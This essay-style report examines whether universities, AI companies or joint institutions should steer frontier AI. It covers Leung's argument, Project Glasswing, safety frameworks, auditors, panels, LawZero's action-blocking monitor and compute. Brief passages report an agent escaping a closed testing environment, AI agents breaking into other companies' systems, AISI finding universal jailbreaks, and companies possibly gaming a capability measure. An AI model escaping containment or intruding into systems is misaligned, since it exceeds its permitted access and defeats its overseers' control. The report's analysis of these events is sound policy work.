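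Lawrence and Montgomery call universities "neutral conveners", although Lawrence's professorship is named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. This kind of neutrality depends on what participants believe about the host, and the company's name in his title may worry some of them.

Weuts and colleagues are more ambitious. They sketch four futures, from a new AI winter to AI that surpasses people, and give universities more to do as AI becomes more capable. In the most advanced case, universities would help create an international convention on monitoring AI, perhaps with the Council of Europe as its secretariat. Countries that joined might get cheaper compute and access to experts from leading AI organisations. Academics could draft such a convention and host the talks, but governments would have to sign it, and somebody else would have to supply most of the compute.

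Convening also requires universities to look beyond their own campuses. Lena Holmberg writes in *Universities need to take the AI debate beyond the campus* (2026), published by the European University Association, that they have mostly concentrated on teaching, examinations, data protection and administration. She wants public authorities, businesses and citizens to have a say in universities' AI strategies. University leaders were due to discuss who is shaping the future of AI, and what part universities should play, at a conference in Perth in November 2026. The conference organiser, the International Association of Universities, printed open letters to these leaders with advice from 34 professors in its magazine, *The Value of Universities in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

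### Sceptics on the inside

Some of the harshest critics of university leadership on AI work in universities. Robbins, a literary scholar and former university administrator who favours AI, argues in an essay that universities have no influence over the pace of frontier development and are too distracted by other disputes to have earned a voice. Robbins also says that most universities slow the public's adjustment to AI because they teach and examine much as they did before.

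Robbins compares universities to the British Post Office in 1879, which had a monopoly on telegraph messages. Its electrician told Parliament that Britain had little need of the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Universities have a monopoly on degrees, so they can change slowly even when faster change would be better for their students.

The evidence for this is strongest on teaching. Robbins cites a 2026 survey by the Digital Education Council of more than 45,000 students and staff in 35 countries. Only 29% of students, and 17% of those in the United States and Canada, thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them in using AI. Students may misjudge their teachers, but these figures make it hard to believe that universities are ready to educate everyone else.

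Other academics see a similar lack of direction. In *Universities are failing this AI moment*, Blekhman (2026) describes some biology laboratories at the University of Chicago that use AI for almost everything and others that ban it, and doubts that each can work out its own policy without guidance from the university. In *What Does AI Leadership Even Mean?* (Rey Agudo, 2026), a Dartmouth academic remarks that buying a chatbot subscription and publishing a think piece hardly qualifies as leadership. Looi and Wong themselves concede that most universities' statements on ethical AI have so far offered principles more than working procedures.

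The Toronto provost agrees with Robbins that universities slow things down, but considers this their purpose. The provost writes that universities exist to question and to make sure that what people build serves society. But a university can slow only what happens on its own campus. Banning chatbots from an essay course doesn't delay OpenAI's next model. The ban may give students time to think, but it shouldn't count as steering frontier AI.

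Robbins's concessions weaken the claim that universities don't matter. Besides citing FlashAttention, Robbins credits Berkeley with PagedAttention, a way of managing memory when a model is running, and with Chatbot Arena, a widely used site for comparing models. Robbins also describes Stanford, Berkeley and MIT as accelerating AI, and accepts that progress would slow without university research. The charge is therefore that a few universities help advance AI while the rest fail to prepare people for it. On this account, neither group has much control over where AI is going.

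### Influence without authority

Supporters argue that universities shape what both governments and AI companies do, because governments need evidence to write sensible rules and companies depend on people whom universities have trained. Universities can't give companies orders, however. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model, they can publish it, but the company decides whether to delay the release.

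The history of the Index gives limited support to the part of this reply about evidence. Companies disclosed more in 2024 without any legal duty, but many stopped cooperating a year later and faced no penalty. Publicity seems to have worked best on firms whose customers cared about disclosure. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Members of the public who use a chatbot have less reason to ask how much computation went into it.

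Law can make the effect last. Companies have been consistently secretive about their training data since the Index began. Academics helped to show where information was missing, and the EU AI Act now requires companies to publish a summary of the data. Companies will find a fine harder to ignore than a low score from Stanford, but regulators could begin imposing penalties in August 2026, so it is too early to say how much better the disclosures will be.

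The argument from training is weaker. AI companies became more secretive over a period when most new AI PhDs were going into industry. If graduates brought university values with them, one would expect these companies to publish freely. Commercial pressure appears to have outweighed whatever those researchers had learned about open science. Individual employees can still press for change from within, as the signatories of the July letter on pacing AI did. Many of them had presumably studied at research universities, but nobody has shown that their education led them to sign.

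## The case for AI companies

The company that built a frontier model can restrict or withdraw it the same day someone discovers a dangerous flaw. A government needs legal authority before it can do that, and a university can only publish a warning. People who want companies to lead begin with this practical advantage, and they also think self-interest can push companies towards rules that are good for everyone.

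### Leung's argument

Jade Leung made this case in 2018, when she was helping to lead GovAI, an AI governance research group she had co-founded. The transcript appeared in 2019 as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*. In her view, governance includes setting rules, agreeing on measurements, obtaining commitments and checking that people keep them. Companies can do much of this without legal power.

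Leung thinks states are ill-equipped to lead while AI governance is still taking shape. A law is written for a technology as it exists at the time, and AI soon changes. Officials without technical expertise tend either to impose restrictions early out of fear or to act too late and do too little. Many of the problems also cross borders, so no single government has the authority to deal with them.

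Staff at AI companies understand the systems and see new results as they arrive, so they can write rules for future systems and adjust them as the technology changes. The companies also have customers, suppliers and employees in many countries, and are used to working under several governments at once.

Leung assumes only that companies pursue profit, which can still give them reasons to write good rules. Biotechnology firms that engaged with regulation too late faced product bans and export controls, so a company has a financial reason to reduce the harm it does before legislators step in. It also has to keep its customers and staff. In 2018 Google, Amazon and Microsoft were responding to public and employee protests over their uses of AI. Every company needs working markets and a stable society, which badly governed AI could destroy.

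Her best example is DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order chose to screen orders for customers who might want to do harm, and most American suppliers were already doing so when screening became US government policy a couple of years later. In cryptography, IBM and other firms developed and sold strong encryption, and much of their work became the American standard before spreading abroad.

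Firms moved first in both cases, but they didn't have to give up much. A DNA supplier loses little by turning away a dangerous customer, whereas an AI company that delays its best model may lose the market. The state was also more involved in the cryptography work than Leung's summary suggests, since the National Security Agency helped shape the IBM design that became the federal standard in 1977. The examples are better evidence that companies can write good standards than that they will give up an advantage over their rivals.

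Leung adds that companies should lead but are not sufficient on their own, because they can't pass laws and an independent group often has to check whether they comply. When a questioner pointed out that AI companies aren't democratic, she replied that one might accept less democracy in return for speed and better-designed rules. She admitted that she hadn't worked out what recourse people would have if the companies went wrong.

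Leung later worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). She then became AISI's chief technology officer and, in August 2025, the prime minister's AI adviser as well. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

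Jade Leung's decision to take a government job doesn't show that she changed her mind. Her GovAI profile lists a paper she co-wrote, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to give enough protection and that governments will have to intervene, perhaps by licensing frontier models. This gives government a larger role than her talk did, but she had already said in the talk that companies couldn't steer AI alone. In her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), she also predicted that states would take more control of AI through tools such as export controls, which the Trump administration has since used against Anthropic.

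### Expertise, information and reach

AI companies still know far more than outsiders about what happens inside them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accepts that the world can't see inside AI companies and offers three measurements to help: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its compute. This supports Leung's point about live information. But part of the companies' advantage comes from secrecy, and a law requiring them to report such figures would reduce that advantage.

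The gap in expertise has narrowed, at least in Britain. AISI, founded five years after Leung's talk, published the results of two years of testing in December 2025. Its testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules, and took minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. But AISI still depends on good relations with the companies, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

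AI companies have global reach. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers in dozens of countries at once without a treaty. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) discusses the claim that technology companies now hold powers that once belonged only to states, and describes how states have tried to regain control over digital technology in response. But a company controls only its own products. OpenAI can't set rules for Anthropic or DeepSeek, and the collective action problem that Leung wanted companies to solve is between companies.

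### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to what Leung had hoped for. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) says Anthropic did this because the model might help attackers unless software makers could first test it against their own defences.

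Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company backed the programme with $100 million in credits for using its model, Claude Mythos. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the invite-only release a departure from how companies had previously released their frontier models. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* and noted that Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

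Anthropic gave up sales to the wider public, at least for a time. The arrangement also served its own interests, because the credits introduced large customers to its product and a wave of attacks using Mythos would have badly damaged its reputation. So the episode fits Leung's claim that self-interest and public benefit can coincide. Anthropic could also act quickly, because it didn't have to wait for a law.

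The results are more mixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Fixing the security flaws found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing has gone much more slowly than finding them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger in which Anthropic records the flaws it discloses. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had announced by early September, 2,736 had reached the ledger and only 202 had been repaired. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports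 that Garrity had counted 217 repairs by November.

These counts may miss repairs that partners made to their own products without announcing them. Still, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also reports that some experts see repair as the bottleneck. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos, but it couldn't make other organisations fix their software. In June, before most of the repairs were done, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use.

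### Voluntary safety frameworks

Several companies have also made general promises about future models in safety frameworks. In these voluntary documents, a company names in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is helping people with only basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, a company can ask novices to work through a simulated attack with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

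The forum post *RSPs are pauses done right* defends the frameworks on grounds much like Leung's. (Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, or RSP.) The author had seen more progress from approaching companies first than from approaching governments. The post also argues that people take the frameworks more seriously because the restrictions apply only once a company's models have abilities that could cause harm.

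Companies can rewrite these promises whenever they like. Some revisions have broadened them, as when Google added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, but others have loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model if adequate safeguards weren't ready, and separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry.

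Both companies were reluctant to accept limits that their rivals didn't face, much as in the two-firm example. Their reluctance is understandable, but it means a framework may protect the public least when competition is strongest.

### A proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

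They favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the correct word after that 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/16), or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. That is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it loss.

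Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on compute: it reflects the gains companies make as they keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores and accepted that this would show competitors where the company stood.

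Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model only as it is after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Models gain many of their most useful skills afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for doing tasks well. A company that had reached the limit could leave its loss unchanged and put more effort into reinforcement learning. It might also be able to game the measure, for instance by choosing training data that made its model look weaker on the test text than it was.

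Better measurement could deal with some of this, but the larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but a private agreement gives society no way to decide this.

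### Why companies struggle to hold back together

Restraint costs AI companies money. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed testing environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that market incentives lead developers to spend too little on safety, partly because other people bear some of the harm.

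An agreement would help only if the important rivals joined, since otherwise the careful companies might lose their lead. Leung said in 2018 that some companies plausibly care a lot about safety and ethics, while others don't and can get away with it. Altman and Brockman want every frontier company to make the commitment, but they can't compel any of them. Willison expected others to match Mythos's abilities before long, in which case even Anthropic's decision to hold it back could only gain time.

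Antitrust law makes agreement between AI companies riskier still. If they jointly delayed better models, customers would be left with worse products, so the delay could look like illegal collusion, and a good motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

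On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Executives who express the same opinion in public haven't necessarily made one, and a company is generally free to delay its own model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

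As Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki's plan is for each company to adopt the common limits individually. That may be easier to defend than a joint contract, but a court could still ask whether each company acted on an understanding that the others would follow.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

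Guidance could clarify, for example, that companies may share accident reports but may not agree on release dates. But it wouldn't stop private customers from suing. An exemption could give companies firmer protection, but it might also shelter agreements really meant to protect profits. The experts' preference for guidance therefore makes sense for exchanging information, but is less help to companies that want to slow down together.

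### Leung's argument eight years on

Leung was right that companies could move first, that they would have the best information, and that their early practices could shape public rules. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish them, much as DNA screening went from company practice to government policy.

Her view of governments has held up less well. Reconsidering the talk two or three years later, a GovAI colleague thought that greater public attention and the European Commission's proposed AI law had weakened the case for company leadership. He still expected companies to be well placed to help develop standards, but not to work out how antitrust law should change. He also doubted that their incentives to serve the public outweighed their other incentives. Leung could be defended on the grounds that she was speaking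 only of the formative stage, but this part of her argument is hard to test because she didn't say when that stage would end.

Self-interest has worked best where caution required relatively little sacrifice or protected a company's reputation. It hasn't produced a binding agreement to slow down, and the companies increasingly ask governments for help. Amodei wants legislation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for national and international standards, with the United States in the lead, and Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has backed independent auditors. Nobody has yet solved the problem of recourse that Leung left open. Unlike unhappy customers and employees, people harmed by a model they never used can't cancel a subscription or resign.

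## The case for joint and new institutions

Governments can give orders, companies have the models, and academics can criticise both without losing sales. People who favour joint or new institutions think steering AI takes all of these strengths, so no existing institution should lead alone. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle found some public support for this in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). Americans who named an institution they would trust to run very capable AI mostly chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.

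The main designs divide up the work differently.

| | Who governs | Who pays | Who does the technical work | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational research centre | Member countries | Member countries, sometimes with companies | The centre's staff and visiting researchers | Nobody, unless a treaty adds inspections |
| Licensed private auditors | A government agency, through licences | The companies under audit | The auditors | Government, through fines and courts |
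| Scientific panels | Governments choose the task, experts write the report | Governments or the United Nations | Mostly academics | Nobody |
| Independent research organisations | Their own boards | Donors or public agencies | Full-time researchers and engineers | Nobody |

### A multinational research centre

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, when none of them could compete alone with American or Soviet science. A "CERN for AI" would pool money and talent in the same way. Its supporters hope to give public researchers the compute that universities lack, in an institution that, unlike a company, would not need to make a profit.

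People use the name "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Some want a public laboratory that works alongside the companies, and others want one that takes over their most advanced work. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for frontier training runs. An international agency would supervise how the facility shared its models, and only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe computing could build up large amounts of compute. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, also makes a case for merging frontier projects into one that is secure and transparent.

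*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for a public laboratory alongside the AI companies. Each member country would appoint one political representative to a governing board. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The board would hire and fire the director and approve important decisions to scale up or release a model. Independent experts would advise the board and audit the laboratory but couldn't overrule the board.

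The planners chose politicians over scientists because AI is already political, and they feared a board that only looked neutral would be open to hidden influence. The centre would therefore share some of the weaknesses of governments. Citizens would have only indirect control, since the board would have no formal outside oversight.

A common objection to institutions with many member countries is that they take too long to negotiate. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, still argue for a treaty like CERN's in *The European Commission is playing with words*. CERN's treaty guarantees money for decades and keeps the laboratory free of direct control by industry or any one country. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that a treaty would take too long, and prefer a "joint undertaking", a type of partnership that already exists in EU law. One joint undertaking, the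 supercomputing body EuroHPC, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it then struggled to recruit, and the EU's auditors found that it had reached only 36 staff in 2023.

Europe has begun to build a similar institution. On December 2, 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its starting budget at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chipmaker AMD. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

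Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that a CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. About €25 billion of that was for data centres. The new laboratory will borrow public computers instead, so it is fairer to compare it with the remaining €5–10 billion, but it is still a much smaller project. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, which is fewer than the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model. However, the founders say they want to look beyond large language models, and new methods may need less compute than the companies' models.

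The laboratory also differs from CERN in getting most of its initial funding from companies. CERN accepts only public funding, which Hoos and Irgens consider essential to its independence. The laboratory's independence will depend largely on how much say the private partners get over what it studies.

Some experts doubt that public laboratories are the right place to start. The EU's AI Office consulted more than 100 experts, and the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports their view that private investment drives frontier AI. They thought Europe should first remove the barriers that hold its companies back, although some also favoured public investment in risky research. The Commission is backing companies too, and in June it chose a consortium led by the Italian firm Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable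 numbers that a model learns in training (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)).

A public laboratory that tries to catch up with OpenAI also raises a safety concern, because it adds another competitor to the race and gives nobody a reason to slow down. Its defenders can answer that it would study problems the companies neglect, such as how to make models reliable, and publish the results. Petropoulos and colleagues add that Europe finds it hard to oversee an industry located mostly elsewhere. Both replies are reasonable, but they support a laboratory that researches safety more than one that competes on capability.

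A merged project, which is still only a proposal, would deal with the race directly by leaving only one developer. But whoever controlled it would have no rival to act as a check, and a single theft or serious mistake could affect all of frontier AI. Supporters can reply that a few companies already hold great power without any public vote, and that the Future of Life Institute's version would put an outside agency over the facility. As a further safeguard, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that their own centre decide in advance which levels of capability should trigger extra oversight, so that nobody has to invent the rules in a crisis. All these checks would depend on governments continuing to respect them, and governments would be more tempted to stop as the project became more powerful.

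### Licensed private auditors

Under a system of licensed auditors, companies would still build AI, and the auditors would make up for governments' difficulty in hiring experts and keeping rules up to date. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the general idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how to meet it. Every company in the market would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose results fell short.

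This should work best where failures are common enough to count. An agency can compare two regulators of self-driving cars by the number of crashes. Disasters such as engineered pandemics are too rare for it to compare auditors of frontier AI this way, so an auditor that keeps missing a serious danger may look competent for years. The agency would have to test the auditors' methods instead, perhaps by planting a flaw in a model to see who finds it. That takes experts too, though probably fewer than examining every model would.

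The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains a weaker version of the idea. It would have CAISI license private auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations", but would require audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. IAPP's *A view from DC* says they would do this twice a year.

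Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, these auditors couldn't impose requirements on a company. But they would report to CAISI and to any state attorney general who opted to receive the reports, so the company couldn't keep their findings from the government. A company that broke its own framework could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, argues for using private auditors on the grounds that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can pay more than most government departments and change their methods without a formal rule-making process. But the draft would also let CAISI pay its experts above the normal federal scale, which would remove part of this advantage.

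Companies would pay the auditors who examine them, and an auditor that wants another contract may hesitate to report problems. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The draft would let CAISI revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent, but this would help only if CAISI found out about the lack of independence.

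Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may work better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a test of this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories later polluted less. CAISI could try something similar, since the draft allows it to collect fees from large developers. But there are so few frontier developers and qualified auditors that random assignment would often pair the same ones again.

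The Act may never pass. Obernolte and Trahan published it as a discussion draft in June 2026, and Transformer reported that summer that they had not introduced it as a bill. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats thought too broad. Some Republicans dislike the override too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, calling it a "non-starter".

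States have gone further. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Other states have considered bills or pilot schemes, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by an author from Fathom, which promotes this kind of auditing. Agreement on the principle has come faster than agreement on the details, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* accepts that people still disagree about what independent verification should look like.

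### Scientific panels

Governments often need a reliable summary of the evidence before they need a new regulator. Scientific panels give them academic expertise that their own departments lack, and give academics a more attentive audience than a journal. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Chatham House notes that researchers have considered adapting it, among other bodies, for AI.

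The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and Britain provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say over the content. They assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the safeguards work, but don't make policy recommendations.

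Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. A panel can show officials which dangers are backed by good evidence and which are still speculative, though it can't remove the dilemma.

A yearly report also dates quickly. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and five months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The team has tried to keep up by publishing shorter updates, two of them in late 2025. It can work faster than the IPCC, whose member governments approve the summaries line by line, but governments that haven't approved the findings this way have less reason to feel bound by them. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

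The United Nations has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or institution. They produce a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI but do not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, which gives the panel a much broader mandate than a group of professors would have. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, cast one of the two votes against.

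Like universities, both panels lack access and authority. They can't order a company to hand over test results, so on many important questions they have to rely on what companies publish.

### Independent research organisations

Some scientists would rather work outside universities than reform them. Academic laboratories depend on short-term grants and on students who need to publish, which makes it hard to keep a team of engineers together on one large project. An independent non-profit can hire such a team without having to sell a product.

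Yoshua Bengio founded a new institution, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It is developing what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. Among other uses, it could supervise AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit, such as 1%.

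LawZero is taking a different technical direction from the leading companies, which shows what an independent organisation can add. But its $30 million in funding is less than a third of what Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers. Even if LawZero solves the scientific problem, somebody else will have to get companies to use its system, because LawZero can't make them and they may not want to if it slows their agents down or blocks too many harmless actions.

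Focused research organisations apply the idea more generally. Each is a temporary institution, run somewhat like a start-up, with a full-time team and a single goal, such as building a dataset or research tool. The goal is usually too large for one academic laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. The US National Science Foundation's X-Labs programme offers public money to similarly organised independent teams, in fields well beyond AI. That could shift some of their dependence from a few wealthy donors to the politicians who set the foundation's budget.

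### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Dividing a job among several institutions makes it easier for each to blame the others. Suppose the draft Great American AI Act became law, and someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers six months after the model's developer passed an audit. The developer could point to the audit, and the auditor could say that the developer had withheld information. CAISI would have licensed the auditor but might never have tested the model.

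The victims couldn't sue the auditor, because the draft gives auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. Without immunity, a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, and few firms would accept the work. But immunity also removes an incentive to be thorough, leaving the loss of a licence as the main deterrent to careless work.

Supporters of the draft can reply that it keeps product liability, so the victims could still sue the developer. State attorneys general could also enforce the law, which Trahan's office presents as a strength because a state could act if the federal government didn't. Giving several enforcers the same power does make the system more robust. Responsibility is more likely to disappear when each institution can assume that another has dealt with a problem.

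Decisions to release a model are the hardest case. The draft requires companies to publish a risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model, but nobody outside the company has to approve the release. The board of the multinational centre that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would approve major releases, which would make it clearer who is responsible. But voters in one country could replace only their own government's representative, and the other members could outvote the replacement.

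## Money, computing power and access to frontier models

Building a frontier model takes huge amounts of compute, as well as data and many engineers. Skilled researchers can examine one with much less compute, but they need the developer's permission to look closely. A university that could never afford to train a rival to Claude might still discover a dangerous flaw in it.

### Who builds notable models

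Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models for 2025, using Epoch AI's list. Companies made 87 of them, academic institutions made one, the two made five together, and other organisations made two. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. As recently as 2023, academia produced 15 notable models and industry 51, according to a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*.

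Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and its criteria favour companies to some extent. One criterion is advancing the state of the art, which often takes a lot of compute, and Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to qualify. Another is citations, which take time to build up. Stanford HAI used the list from February 12, 2026, when models released the previous autumn had had little time to be cited. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the academic figure for 2025 may rise, though it would have to rise a long way to match the figure for 2023.

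The count also leaves out some of what universities do. Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University in Beijing with four notable models in 2025, but academic institutions working without companies made only one worldwide, so most of Tsinghua's must have been joint projects. FlashAttention isn't counted because it is a method rather than a model, even if many of the listed models use it. The figures are good evidence that companies train nearly all the prominent systems, but much weaker evidence about where the ideas come from.

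### Apertus, a public model

Only two of the 2025 models came from Europe, one from Britain and one from France. The list therefore leaves out Apertus, probably the most ambitious language model that universities have built. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is fully open, so anyone can download its weights (the learned parameters), training code and training data.

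*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained this version on 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads, from more than 1,800 languages. They used up to 4,096 chips at a time and estimate that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ computing operations. A standard rule of thumb, that a model needs about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to learn from the error, gives a similar total of six times 70 billion times 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴.

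Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The university-built model Apertus took about a fifteenth of 10²⁶. This comparison somewhat understates the gap, because companies also use compute for experiments and for serving customers. Still, it suggests that a wealthy country's universities can afford a training run fairly close in scale to a commercial one.

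The results are further behind. The Apertus team released version 1.5 in July 2026, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other models that anyone can download. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for models answering without reasoning at length first.

| Test | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
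| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
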